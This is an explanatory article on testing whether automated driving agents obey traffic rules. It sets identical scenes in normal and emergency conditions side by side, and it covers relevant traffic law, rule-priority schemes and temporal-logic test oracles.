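# Testing whether automated driving agents obey traffic rules in normal and emergency conditions

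## What a paired rule-compliance test is

A paired rule-compliance test checks whether the software that drives an automated vehicle obeys a traffic rule, and whether an emergency changes its behaviour. The tester runs the software through the same traffic scene twice, first in ordinary conditions and then with an emergency added, and scores both runs against the same rule. The rule might be to stop for a pedestrian or to stay on one side of a solid line.

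In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems comply with traffic rules, and the systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. Competent humans sometimes break traffic rules when something blocks the lane or an ambulance needs to get past, so a count of violations alone can mislead.

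In an example test, a driverless car comes up behind a school bus that has stopped to let children off. The bus's red lights are flashing, and state law in the US requires the traffic behind to wait. In the first run, the car's passenger is on the way to work. In the second, the passenger has chest pains and the car is heading for a hospital. The road and the bus are the same in both runs, and the same child steps down at the same second. The test checks whether the car waits both times.

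The car under test is called the ego vehicle. *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) defines it as the vehicle whose viewpoint the test adopts, or the one with a task to perform in the test. The driving agent is the software that chooses the ego vehicle's actions, and it may be a logic-based planner, a policy learned from data or a language model. The road, the bus, the child and the order of events together make a scenario. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) uses a standard definition of a scenario as a sequence of scenes that unfolds over time from an initial scene, for which the scenario's author may also specify actions, events, goals and values.

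Two more terms complete the set. The trigger is the event that makes the rule apply, here the flashing red lights. The oracle, a term from software testing, is the procedure that marks a run as passed or failed. For the bus it could be as simple as "fail if the ego vehicle passes the bus while the lights are flashing". Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, write all this down formally. Their scenario is a tuple of five items,

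S = ⟨A_init, A_dest, O, T, t⟩,

which stand for the ego vehicle's starting point, its destination, the other traffic objects, the colours of the traffic signals at each moment, and a time limit. Their oracle is a function that takes a scenario, a version of the driving software and a set of violations to look for, and returns a tick or a cross.

Wan and colleagues also describe why a pair of tests is informative, though they use the reasoning for debugging. The tester removes one circumstance, runs the test again, and sees whether the outcome changes. This works only if nothing else changes between the runs. If the second run adds both a drive to the hospital and rain, the tester cannot tell which one caused a failure.

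### What counts as an emergency

Studies use the word "emergency" for three quite different situations, and the right answer is not the same in all of them.

The passenger with chest pains makes the trip urgent, but road conditions are normal. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) describes this kind of emergency, in which an agent has a high-stakes goal, such as helping in a rescue, that it can reach only by breaking some rule. The emergency does not excuse breaking every rule. In the paper's example, speeding by a few miles per hour carries one penalty point, while driving on when a school bus has stopped or pedestrians are crossing carries three, the most on the scale. A child at the bus is in just as much danger when the passenger is ill, so the car should wait in both the normal and the emergency run.

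If the passenger is healthy but an ambulance is behind the car, the right action changes between the normal and emergency runs. Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, simulate a car on a road with a solid line, which it normally may not cross. When an emergency vehicle needs to pass, the car must either cross the line to make way or keep its lane until the line becomes dashed. They treat crossing as the lawful choice because the duty to yield overrides the duty to keep the lane.

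It also changes in an immediate hazard, where obeying the rule would cause danger or leave the car stuck. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane, the centre line is solid, and the oncoming lane is clear for a long way. A car that respects the line will wait behind the tree until someone clears it. This is a realistic worry, since Wan and colleagues note that automated vehicles have stopped unexpectedly on real roads. In the ambulance case, a second traffic rule requires the car to cross the line, but here the reason to cross is that the rule against it no longer serves any purpose.

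The three senses also differ in which part of the scenario they alter. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) divides a scenario into the ego vehicle, its activities or goals, its static environment and its dynamic environment. A fallen tree changes the static environment, an ambulance changes the dynamic environment, and an urgent trip changes only the goals. Road-facing cameras can detect a tree or an ambulance but not the urgency of a trip, so someone has to give the agent that information as a message, a deadline or a setting. The five-item tuple above has no item for urgency, because its time limit only sets when the test ends. If the agent has no input for urgency, both runs test the same condition, and the tester learns nothing about how the car handles urgency when it waits for the bus both times.

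### Same-answer and changed-answer pairs

The school bus example is a same-answer pair because the agent should follow the rule in both conditions. The ambulance and fallen tree examples are changed-answer pairs because the agent should follow the rule in normal conditions but break it in the emergency. The type of pair depends on both the rule and the emergency. A solid line with a fallen tree across the lane makes a changed-answer pair, but the same line with a sick passenger and an open road makes a same-answer pair, because being in a hurry doesn't justify driving on the wrong side of the road.

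A test suite needs both kinds, as two simple agents show. Tummala and Inclezan describe an earlier planning framework by Harders and Inclezan in which the agent can run in different modes. In "Safe" mode, a plan may never include a forbidden action, whatever the benefit, so every rule is a hard constraint. In "Risky" mode, which Harders and Inclezan meant for emergencies, the planner looks for the shortest plan and ignores the rules. One of the two agents would be a car that always runs in Safe mode. The other would be a car that normally runs in Safe mode but switches to Risky in any emergency.

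| Agent | Stopped school bus, urgent trip (should wait both times) | Fallen tree, solid line (should cross only when the tree is there) |
|---|---|---|
| Never breaks a rule | Passes | Fails: stays behind the tree |
| Drops every rule in an emergency | Fails if passing the bus is the shorter plan | Passes |
| Drops only the rule that should give way | Passes | Passes |

The always-obedient car would get full marks on a suite of only school-bus and pedestrian pairs, even though it never takes the emergency into account. So would the car that drops every rule on a suite of only fallen-tree pairs. Each kind of pair can catch only one of these cars, so a suite needs both kinds to distinguish an agent that judges the cases correctly from either car.

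A planner in Risky mode ignores traffic rules, so it crosses a line only where that shortens its route. Moving over for an ambulance usually doesn't shorten the route, and the duty to yield is itself one of the rules the planner ignores. The car could therefore drive around the tree but still block the ambulance, which is a reason to include both emergencies among the changed-answer pairs.

A vehicle can also pass the school-bus pair by never moving, so Wan and colleagues check whether it reached its destination and count failure to arrive as a separate violation. For this check to be fair, the time limit must be long enough for a car to wait properly for the children and still arrive.

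A paired test requires someone to decide the right answer before the first run. The oracle only applies its author's judgement about whether the hospital trip excuses breaking a rule.

### Why testers stage scenes instead of counting miles

Scenario-based testing came to cars from software engineering, as *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) recounts. Before that, carmakers validated driver-assistance systems largely by driving long distances and seeing what went wrong. Steimle and colleagues say this would take too much time and money for automated vehicles, a problem they call, after Wachenfeld and Winner, the "approval trap". Research projects such as aFAS, ENABLE-S3 and PEGASUS developed scenarios as an alternative. PEGASUS, led by the German economics ministry, sorted scenarios by how abstract they are. *Development of freeway-based test scenarios for applying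 new car assessment program* describes the most specific level, at which every parameter has a definite value so that a tester can reproduce the experiment. Both scenarios in a pair must be this specific for the tester to know that only the emergency differs.

One argument against judging safety by mileage is that it takes too many miles. If deaths occur at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving N miles without one is e^(−λN). For N miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher than λ, that chance must be at most 0.05, so N must be at least ln(20)/λ, or roughly 3/λ. The human benchmark in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which puts N at about 275 million miles. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds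 of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which existing fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive.

Conflicts between a traffic rule and an emergency are even rarer in ordinary driving. Suppose, for illustration, that one trip in 200 meets a stopped school bus and one in 10,000 carries a passenger with a medical emergency. If the two are independent, they coincide on one trip in two million. Even when they do, there is no matching trip without the emergency for comparison. Crash statistics also miss most of the violations a rule-compliance test is meant to detect, because a car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody.

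### Where a pair can run

Researchers and manufacturers test driving agents in four settings. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to use three of them: simulation, track tests and real-world trials. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a French transport ministry document, explains that the UN working group on validation methods adds auditing to these. The regulation also requires validated virtual test environments, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

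The remaining setting, the grid world, is a research tool with discrete locations and time steps and little or no vehicle physics. Tummala and Inclezan use fourteen numbered locations, and their agent can either drive between two connected locations at a chosen speed or stop. Whether pedestrians are crossing at location 4 is given to the agent as a true-or-false fact, so it never has to detect them. It also has no braking distance. These simplifications make the oracle exact and isolate the choice of whether to obey, but success on the map provides little evidence about how a car would behave when it has to detect the pedestrian first.

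A driving simulator adds vehicle physics and moving traffic, and often simulated sensor data. In closed-loop simulation, unlike in a replayed recording, the agent's actions change what happens next. Simulators are especially useful for paired tests because they can repeat a situation exactly, as *Method of Evaluating Multiple Scenarios in a Single Simulation Run* points out, and run thousands of tests in a short time. Other road users are a weakness of simulation. In the specification by Wan and colleagues, each of them follows waypoints fixed in advance, so a simulated pedestrian steps out on schedule even in front of a car that isn't slowing down, when a real one might stay on the kerb. *Scenario Factory 2.0* (Finkeldei, Thees and colleagues, 2025) can couple its scenarios to traffic simulators, in which the surrounding vehicles respond. Responsive traffic is more realistic, but once the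 ego vehicle acts differently in the two runs of a pair, the traffic in them is no longer the same.

A closed-track test uses a physical car with real sensors, brakes and tyres on real tarmac, and dummies or robots stand in for the people it might hit. NHTSA, the US federal road-safety agency, wants its own closed-course tests to be repeatable, which requires precise control of several moving actors at once and is hard to arrange. *Review on Functional Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists high cost, long duration and a narrow range of scenarios among the drawbacks of field tests. Track tests also leave out the unscripted behaviour of strangers, and the passenger's emergency is still staged.

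On public roads, automated cars encounter real ambulances and school buses, but testers can't control the conditions. Waymo's robotaxis, for example, have driven past school buses when they should have stopped. An investigator can establish that the car broke the rule in such an incident, but there is no matching run to compare it with. To learn whether an emergency would have changed what the car did, someone has to recreate the scene in a simulator or on a track and run it with and without the emergency.

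## Which traffic rules may give way in an emergency

Traffic law specifies the correct behavior for many paired tests. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) explains that each US state writes its own code, but all borrow from a model text, the Uniform Vehicle Code. Washington State's code is a fair example of how these codes treat school buses, pedestrians, emergency vehicles and solid lines.

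| Situation | What the driver must do | Exceptions that matter here |
|---|---|---|
| School bus stopped for children with its signals on | Stop before reaching the bus, from either direction, and wait until it moves off or the signals go out | Oncoming drivers on a divided road, or on one with three or more lanes, need not stop |
| Pedestrian on a crossing | Stop, and stay stopped, while the person is on the driver's half of the road or within one lane of it | None for an urgent journey |
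| Emergency vehicle approaching with siren and lights | Pull over to the right-hand edge, clear of any intersection, and stop until it has passed | A police officer may direct otherwise |
| Solid line marking a no-passing zone | Keep to the right of the line | The driver may cross if an obstruction makes it necessary, but must yield to oncoming traffic |

A driver in Washington who goes round an obstruction, such as a fallen tree, obeys the law as long as oncoming traffic goes first. It is less clear what else counts as an obstruction. D'Amato and colleagues would let a developer program a car to treat a double-parked vehicle as one, but a tester who uses a slow tractor or a queue of traffic would first need to decide whether it counts.

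The law on emergency vehicles varies more from place to place. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light with an ambulance stuck behind it. In Germany, the car may cross the stop line to let the ambulance through, according to *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Manas and Paschke, 2022), which bases this on the German road code and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to let emergency vehicles pass while complying with all traffic signs. The same scene is therefore a changed-answer pair in Germany and a same-answer pair in Britain. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) says that human drivers can use discretion to go through a red light for an ambulance, but British drivers who do this are relying on the police not to prosecute.

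None of these codes gives private drivers much leeway on urgent trips. Britain exempts emergency service vehicles on emergency business from speed limits, but not a parent driving a sick child. Speeding is also a strict liability offence, as Reed and colleagues point out, so the prosecution only has to prove the speed. Section 34 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, which they quote, is more lenient. It forbids driving on footpaths and on land that isn't part of a road, but a court cannot convict a driver who proves they did so for the purpose of "saving life or extinguishing fire or meeting any other like emergency".

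Courts sometimes clarify vague traffic rules. Texas requires drivers to stay in their lane as nearly as practical, and in *Leming v. Texas* (2016) the state's Court of Criminal Appeals explained that drivers commit no offence by leaving the lane to some degree, when prudent, to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed out of a bike lane. A Florida court, however, read a parking rule literally and held that stopping more than 12 inches from the kerb justified a traffic stop. Each ruling binds only its own state, and D'Amato and colleagues note that few traffic violations ever reach an appeal court, so most rules have no such guidance.

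### The necessity defence

A driver with no exemption may still have a defence of necessity. This is an affirmative defence, in which the driver admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. D'Amato and colleagues cite *People v. Morris*, a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, in which the judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

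The conditions are strict. Florida's standard instructions to juries, which D'Amato and colleagues reproduce, require all of the following:

1. The defendant reasonably believed there was a danger or emergency, and had not intentionally caused it.
2. It threatened significant harm to the defendant or someone else.
3. The threatened harm was real, imminent and impending.
4. The defendant had no reasonable way to avoid it except by committing the offence.
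5. The defendant committed the offence in order to avoid it.
6. The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused.

A car that passes a stopped school bus because its passenger has chest pains would probably fail this test. The passenger's danger may be real and imminent, but the car could wait the short time until the children are clear, and passing the bus risks hitting a child. Speeding to a hospital on an empty road is more likely to meet the test because it puts few other people at risk, although a jury might still question why nobody called an ambulance.

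Necessity can excuse a driver for breaking a traffic rule, but it doesn't oblige the driver to break it. A car that keeps to the speed limit on an emergency trip to the hospital commits no offence, so a tester who fails it needs some reason other than traffic law. But a car that ignores the duty to pull over for an ambulance does break the law. Testers therefore have to decide whether an emergency permits the car to depart from a rule or requires it to. If the departure is only permitted, the car should pass whether or not it follows the rule.

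### Three questions from the Law Commissions

In their consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2018), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit within accepted tolerances, or edge through pedestrians.

Reed and colleagues reviewed the published answers to the first two questions from a consultation with 178 respondents. Most accepted mounting the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would also allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, though the Highway Code advises drivers against it. Only about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving, and a minority would never allow it. On speeding, some respondents allowed no exceptions. Others would let a car exceed the limit to finish overtaking before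 it met oncoming traffic, and one suggestion was a maximum of five or ten seconds. None of them wanted cars to go much faster than the limit or to speed just because an occupant asked. Respondents thus gave some support to exceptions for immediate hazards and emergency vehicles, but very little to an exception for urgent trips.

The commissions published their final report in January 2022. *Summary of Law Commission recommendations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, mentions a proposed forum to consider how road rules should develop and to advise the government. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and in June 2026 the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) set out ten draft safety principles for consultation. The first is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code. Others are that they should behave predictably, interact safely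 with emergency services, and minimise harm when risks arise. None of the ten states when a vehicle may break one rule to satisfy another, so testers in Britain still have no official answer to the three questions, eight years after the earlier consultation.

### Turning the law into instructions for a car

D'Amato and colleagues argue that designers don't need new laws to handle these conflicts. They treat driving as a social contract whose terms are the whole legal system, including the necessity defence and the duty of care (the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm other road users). They derive four principles for an automated driving system from this view.

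- **Principle 0.** It keeps its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach the duty it owes one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1.** It sets aside a traffic rule when this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, when no lawful manoeuvre would do, when it predicts greater harm from obeying, and when it breaches no duty to anyone else.
- **Principle 2A.** Otherwise it obeys every explicit rule.
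- **Principle 2B.** Where a rule calls for judgement, with words such as "practicable", it may choose the reading that keeps traffic moving, provided the risk is reasonable.

Three nested boundaries around the car make this computable. The outermost is the ride-comfort boundary, and anything closer may force the car to brake or swerve in a way that passengers find unpleasant. Inside it, the duty-of-care boundary marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care in the current conditions. The collision boundary lies at or near the car's own surface. When the planner predicts that a hazard will cross the collision boundary, it first looks for a path that avoids the collision, obeys the law and keeps a proper distance from everyone. If there isn't one, it looks for a legal, collision-free path that keeps a proper distance from everyone except the hazard. It may break a traffic rule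 only if that also fails, and the path must then end with the car back within the law or in a safe state. If no path avoids the collision, the car brakes and steers as hard as it can to make the collision less severe, still without involving anyone else.

A predicted breach of the duty-of-care boundary does not by itself justify breaking a rule. This makes Principle 1 much narrower than the necessity defence it comes from. A passenger with chest pains is not an imminent collision, so a car built on these principles would keep to the speed limit on the way to hospital, even where a court might excuse a human driver for speeding. Every urgent trip is therefore a same-answer pair. The car can still get round a fallen tree, but only under Principle 2B and only where the local code has an exception for obstructions. If the code has none, D'Amato and colleagues advise the developer to raise the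 matter with the regulator.

In the trolley problem, someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. The driverless version asks whom a car should hit when it must hit somebody. Principle 0 departs from the usual solution by forbidding a car to steer into a bystander to spare others, regardless of how many people that would save.

### Common sense instead of trolley dilemmas

*From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, 2021) argues against testing automated vehicles with trolley dilemmas, because these have limited use for engineers and lawyers. An earlier article by De Freitas and others, *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, called them too contrived to be of practical use and unsuitable for decisions about safety. When a person passes a driving test, society presumes that they have enough common sense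 to cope with situations the test left out. The 2021 paper argues that this presumption shouldn't extend to automated vehicles, so their common sense has to be tested directly. It still uses hard cases to diagnose behaviour, but gives them realistic premises and makes the result part of testing on road rules.

Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas* reports that the qualities to look for in a car's driving are that it is safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. "Uniform" means that the car treats seemingly similar situations alike, which is close to what a same-answer pair measures. De Freitas and colleagues also suggest a hierarchy of preferences, for instance safety first, road rules second and traffic flow third. A car that followed this order strictly would wait behind a fallen tree indefinitely wherever the law has no exception for obstructions,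 because going round the tree only helps traffic flow. They recognise this problem and add that, to drive in a practical way, a car must be able to determine when to violate the rules and by how much. This is sensible, but whoever writes the test must still decide which violations are acceptable, which is the hardest part of the question.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends trolley problems and rejects objections to them, including what he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument". Like trolley problems, paired tests hold a scene fixed and change one morally relevant fact, but they involve much more ordinary situations. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, a study of trolley-style choices, recommends that future research examine more likely dilemmas, such as whether a car should speed for a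 passenger with a serious condition.

### The case for obeying every rule

Some people would prefer that automated cars never made exceptions to traffic rules. Norbury, writing for the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety in *Response to the Law Commissions ‘joint preliminary consultation paper’ on Automated Vehicles*, says that automated vehicles should comply with traffic laws. D'Amato and colleagues largely agree, except when a collision is imminent. They argue that if cars reliably obey the code, legislators can change how cars drive by changing the code, which they can't do with human drivers who ignore it. Otherwise, each manufacturer chooses which laws its cars will follow.

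Predictability is another reason to obey the rules. Pedestrians step out on a green signal because they expect cars to stop at red, and Reed and colleagues suggest that a car that doesn't may be driving without reasonable consideration for others. However, they also report Goodall's finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall thinks where and when the automated vehicles stopped at intersections probably contributed. Drivers expect each other to do what people normally do, which is not always what the code requires, so strict obedience can surprise them. This is a good argument for flexibility in small matters, such as how sharply to slow for a lower limit, but it would be a bad reason to run a red light.

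People may also abuse exceptions. Some respondents to the Law Commissions warned that any tolerance above the speed limit would become the new limit. An exception for sick passengers is even easier to exploit, since anyone who is late for work can claim to have chest pains. Automated vehicles record their speed, braking and position, so an investigator can review every exception afterwards, which is rarely possible with human drivers. However, these records can't show whether a passenger was ill. Exceptions that depend on what the car's sensors detect outside, such as a person in the road, are harder to abuse.

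The most serious objection to letting a car break traffic rules in an emergency is that it may misjudge whether there is one. Reed and colleagues stress that a car allowed to mount the pavement in an emergency must first recognise the emergency, and that no set of training data covers every case. Because emergencies are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose one trip in 10,000 carries a passenger with a real medical emergency, and the car detects all of these but also raises a false alarm on 1% of other trips. In 10,000 trips it will raise about 101 alarms, of which only one is real. If it breaks a rule each time, about 100 of those violations will be unnecessary.

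The importance of the risk of error depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A car that mistakes a large cardboard box for a solid obstruction does little harm by crossing the line when the oncoming lane is clear. But if it wrongly decides that its passenger is dying and drives past a school bus, it endangers a child for no benefit. The risk of error is therefore a strong argument against exceptions for urgent trips, and a weaker one against exceptions for hazards that the car can check before it moves.

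Reed and colleagues conclude that fixed rules can't cover every case, and want legislators to define an "ethical goal function", a mathematical formula that scores possible outcomes according to society's values, with safety foremost. The car would choose the action with the highest score. They prefer this to leaving the values to manufacturers, or to passengers with a dial for selfishness, which another group of researchers had proposed. Reed and colleagues would calculate exceptions case by case, whereas D'Amato and colleagues would write them down in advance as narrow conditions. Narrow conditions are easier to test because the tester can look up the right answer. With a goal function, the tester has to compute the answer for each scene, and a slightly different estimate of the risks could reverse it.

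### Ranking the rules

A priority order is a more formal way to say which rule should give way. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced one in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) for the cars they were developing at nuTonomy. In a rulebook, a rule is a function that scores a possible outcome, meaning everything that the ego vehicle and the other road users do. It returns zero for full compliance and larger numbers for worse violations. A speed-limit rule might return the number of seconds the car spent above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as it can.

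A rulebook is a set of such rules together with an order of importance, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule r on which x does worse, there is a more important rule r′ on which x does better:

if r(x) > r(y), then there is some r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y).

D'Amato and colleagues give the example of a car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line when a pedestrian steps out, too close for the car to stop. It can brake in its lane and hit the pedestrian (outcome a), or cross the line into the empty oncoming lane and miss them (outcome b). Let C be the rule against collisions and L the rule against crossing the line, with C ranked above L, and let each violation score 1.

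| | C, no collisions | L, no crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| a: stay in lane | 1 | 0 |
| b: cross the line | 0 | 1 |

Outcome b is worse on L but better on C, which is more important, so b is at least as good as a. The reverse is not true, because a is worse on C and no rule above C makes up for it. The car therefore crosses the line. If the pedestrian stays on the kerb, both outcomes score 0 on C, and b is worse on L with nothing to make up for it, so the car keeps its lane. The same ranking gives the right answer in both runs, so the car needs no separate emergency mode.

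Suppose nobody has ranked C and L. With the pedestrian in the road, outcome a is worse on C and outcome b is worse on L, and neither is better on a more important rule that would make up for it. The rulebook then ranks neither outcome above the other, and a planner that follows it may hit the pedestrian without violating its specification. Few designers would leave those two rules unranked, but they could easily overlook a less dramatic pair.

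Censi and colleagues give an example with an obstacle and four possible paths. Path a ends behind the obstacle. Path b stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle. Paths c and d leave the lane and keep a safe distance, and d is longer than c. The rule against getting blocked ranks highest and the rule for short paths ranks lowest. The clearance and lane-keeping rules are between them and are not ranked against each other. Every other path beats a, and c beats d, but b is not comparable with c or d. If the designer ranks lane keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the order is c, d, b, a.

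Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as useful because they leave developers free to settle details that the people writing the specification don't care about. In a paired test, however, the gaps can mislead the tester. An oracle that accepts only c would fail a car that chose b, although both paths satisfy the rulebook. The tester also can't infer much from a change of behaviour between the two runs if the planner could choose either path in both.

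Even a complete ranking can be controversial once a collision is unavoidable. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues fed a planner false detections of two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, both approaching slowly, while the ego vehicle was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. They limited its braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of 9.5² / (2 × 3.5), or about 12.9 metres. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the ego vehicle's fault, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there. In D'Amato and colleagues' pedestrian scenario, the ego vehicle also brakes in its own lane when there is a car in the oncoming lane, even though it will hit the person. A rulebook that ranked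 collisions only by the energy transferred to human bodies might well favour hitting the oncoming car, because seat belts and the bonnet help protect its occupants.

Defeasible rules are another way to express priorities. Such a rule holds by default but gives way when a stronger rule applies and contradicts it. In the pedestrian example, the default might be "do not cross a solid line", and the stronger rule "cross if that is the only way to avoid a person and the oncoming lane is clear". Without the pedestrian, the stronger rule does not apply and the default stands. If both rules apply and nobody has specified which is stronger, neither conclusion follows in a cautious defeasible logic, so the car gets no instruction about the line. Lawyers write statutes in a similar way, stating a general duty and then its exceptions, and Manas and Paschke mention earlier work that applied this kind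 of logic to the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. A rulebook is used to compare how badly each outcome breaks each rule, while defeasible rules in their basic form only determine which instruction applies.

Manas and Paschke distinguish an exception, in which a rule doesn't apply or another overrides it, from a violation, in which someone breaks a rule that does apply. They wrote the German red-light rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, and included the exception for emergency vehicles. A car satisfies their rule if it stops before the line, or if it crosses with an emergency vehicle behind it. Manas and Paschke edited simulated scenarios by hand because public driving datasets contain few such cases. In one version, the car crosses the line to make way for an ambulance. In the other, they moved the car's path so that the car stays behind the line, but left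 the ambulance's path unchanged, so the ambulance hits the car.

Both versions contain the ambulance and differ only in what the car does, so they test the oracle rather than a driving agent. They also show how easily an exception can be written incorrectly. Manas and Paschke count the waiting car as a failure because it should have given way, but a car that stops before the line satisfies the first half of the "or" whether or not an ambulance is behind it. A rule in that form permits the car to make way but doesn't require it to. To catch a car that blocks an ambulance without being hit, the oracle needs a separate rule requiring the car to let the ambulance through.

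## How a pair of scenarios is built and scored

To build a pair, a tester chooses a rule, writes it as a formula that a computer can check, and places the rule's trigger where the agent must respond to it. The tester then copies the scene, adds the emergency to the copy, and writes down the expected answer for each run before the agent drives either one. A mistake at any stage can make the agent pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the emergency.

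### From a legal rule to a formula

In *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections*, Karimi and Duggirala divide the sentences of California's driver handbook into definitions, contexts in which a rule applies, and the rules themselves. They recommend choosing the context first, because the same word can require different actions in different places. In the handbook, "yield" can mean slowing down at a sign, moving right to let a faster car past, or reversing up a steep road. Some rules also override others: at most junctions without signs, a driver yields to a vehicle that arrives from the right at the same time, but at a T-junction the traffic on the through road goes first. For the school bus, a suitable context is a two-lane road with the car behind the bus, because the exceptions in Washington's law apply only to oncoming drivers on wider or divided roads.

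Temporal logic, the notation that Manas and Paschke used for the German red-light rule, can then express the duty exactly. Its two basic operators are G, for "at all times", and F, for "at some time". Let x be the position of the car's front bumper along the road, and x_stop the furthest point at which the car may wait. The school-bus rule becomes

G(signals on → x ≤ x_stop).

The arrow means "if … then". At every moment of the run, if the signals are on, the front of the car must not be past the stopping point. A program can check this from a log that records the car's position and the state of the signals several times a second.

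*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) expresses 14 of its 19 driving rules this way. Its speed-limit rule has the form G(speed < limit), and its progress rule has the form F(car inside the target area). Both operators can have a time window, so F[0,3](speed < 0.5) means that the car's speed is below 0.5 at some point in the next three seconds.

### Measuring the margin

A formula gives a yes or a no, but testers often want to know how close the car came to the other answer. Robustness measures this. For the school-bus rule, it is the smallest distance between the car and the stopping point while the signals are on:

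ρ = min (x_stop − x(t)), over all times t at which the signals are on.

Suppose the stopping point is at 40 m. A car that halts at 37 m has a robustness of 40 − 37 = +3. One that reaches 46 m before the signals go out has a robustness of 40 − 46 = −6. The car passes if the number is positive and fails if it is negative. Some tools reverse the sign, including *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022), which searches for violations of traffic law.

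Robustness can show an effect that pass-or-fail results miss. If the car stops at 32 m on the ordinary trip and at 39.5 m with the sick passenger, it passes both times, but its margin shrinks from 8 m to 0.5 m. The emergency has changed how the car drives, and on a wet road it might have failed the second run.

Negative scores need more careful interpretation because the same offence can score differently depending on how long the bus's signals stay on. A car that drives past the bus at a steady 10 metres per second scores −20 if the signals go out two seconds after it passes the stopping point, and −60 if they stay on for six. Chang and colleagues had the opposite problem with their rule against leaving the drivable area. They first measured how much of the car was outside the area, but this number stops growing once the whole car is outside, so they added a term for the car's distance from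 the edge.

The designer has to decide how to combine violations over time. For the rule about keeping clear of other vehicles, Chang and colleagues normally use the worst moment. They also tried the sum of all violations, which penalises a car for many small encroachments and can reverse which of two trajectories scores better. Scores for different rules aren't comparable, because one might measure metres past a school bus and another kilometres per hour over the limit. Weighing one rule against another requires a priority order like the rulebooks in the previous section.

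### Formulas that give the wrong verdict

The school-bus formula has a serious defect, because it can fail a car that has done nothing wrong. Suppose the car is at 52 m, 12 m past the stopping point, when the bus driver switches the signals on. The "if" part is now true and x is greater than x_stop, so the oracle fails the car with a robustness of −12 or worse. A car just short of the stopping point has a similar problem, because it can't stop in time. At 50 km/h, braking at 3.5 metres per second squared, it needs about 28 m to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act.

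The repair is to apply the duty only to cars that had room to stop:

G((signals on and b) → x ≤ x_stop),

where b is true if the car was at least its stopping distance behind the line at the moment the signals came on. Sun and colleagues make a similar distinction for yellow lights, between cars that have reached the stop line and cars that still have room to stop. The value of b has to be stored when the signals come on and used for the rest of the run. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, include an operator in their logic for this purpose, which saves a value from one scene for use in later ones.

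People who know temporal logic well still make mistakes with it. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked users with a working knowledge of it to translate plain English requirements. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds the speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One user wrote

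F[0,30](speed > 100 → G[0,20](speed > 100)),

which is true of every possible run. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment and the whole implication is true. If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, then it stays above 100 for the 20 seconds after the start. A parked car would pass. The correct formula has no arrow: F[0,30] G[0,20](speed > 100).

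The school-bus rule would fail in a similar way if someone wrote F instead of G, because any car would then pass the test as long as the signals were off at some point in the run. Dokhanchi and colleagues built a program that detects formulas that are always true or always false, or that have parts that make no difference. A simpler precaution is to try the oracle on a few invented logs before testing any agent. For the bus rule, the logs could show a car that waits, one that drives past, one that had already passed when the signals came on, and one that was too close to stop.

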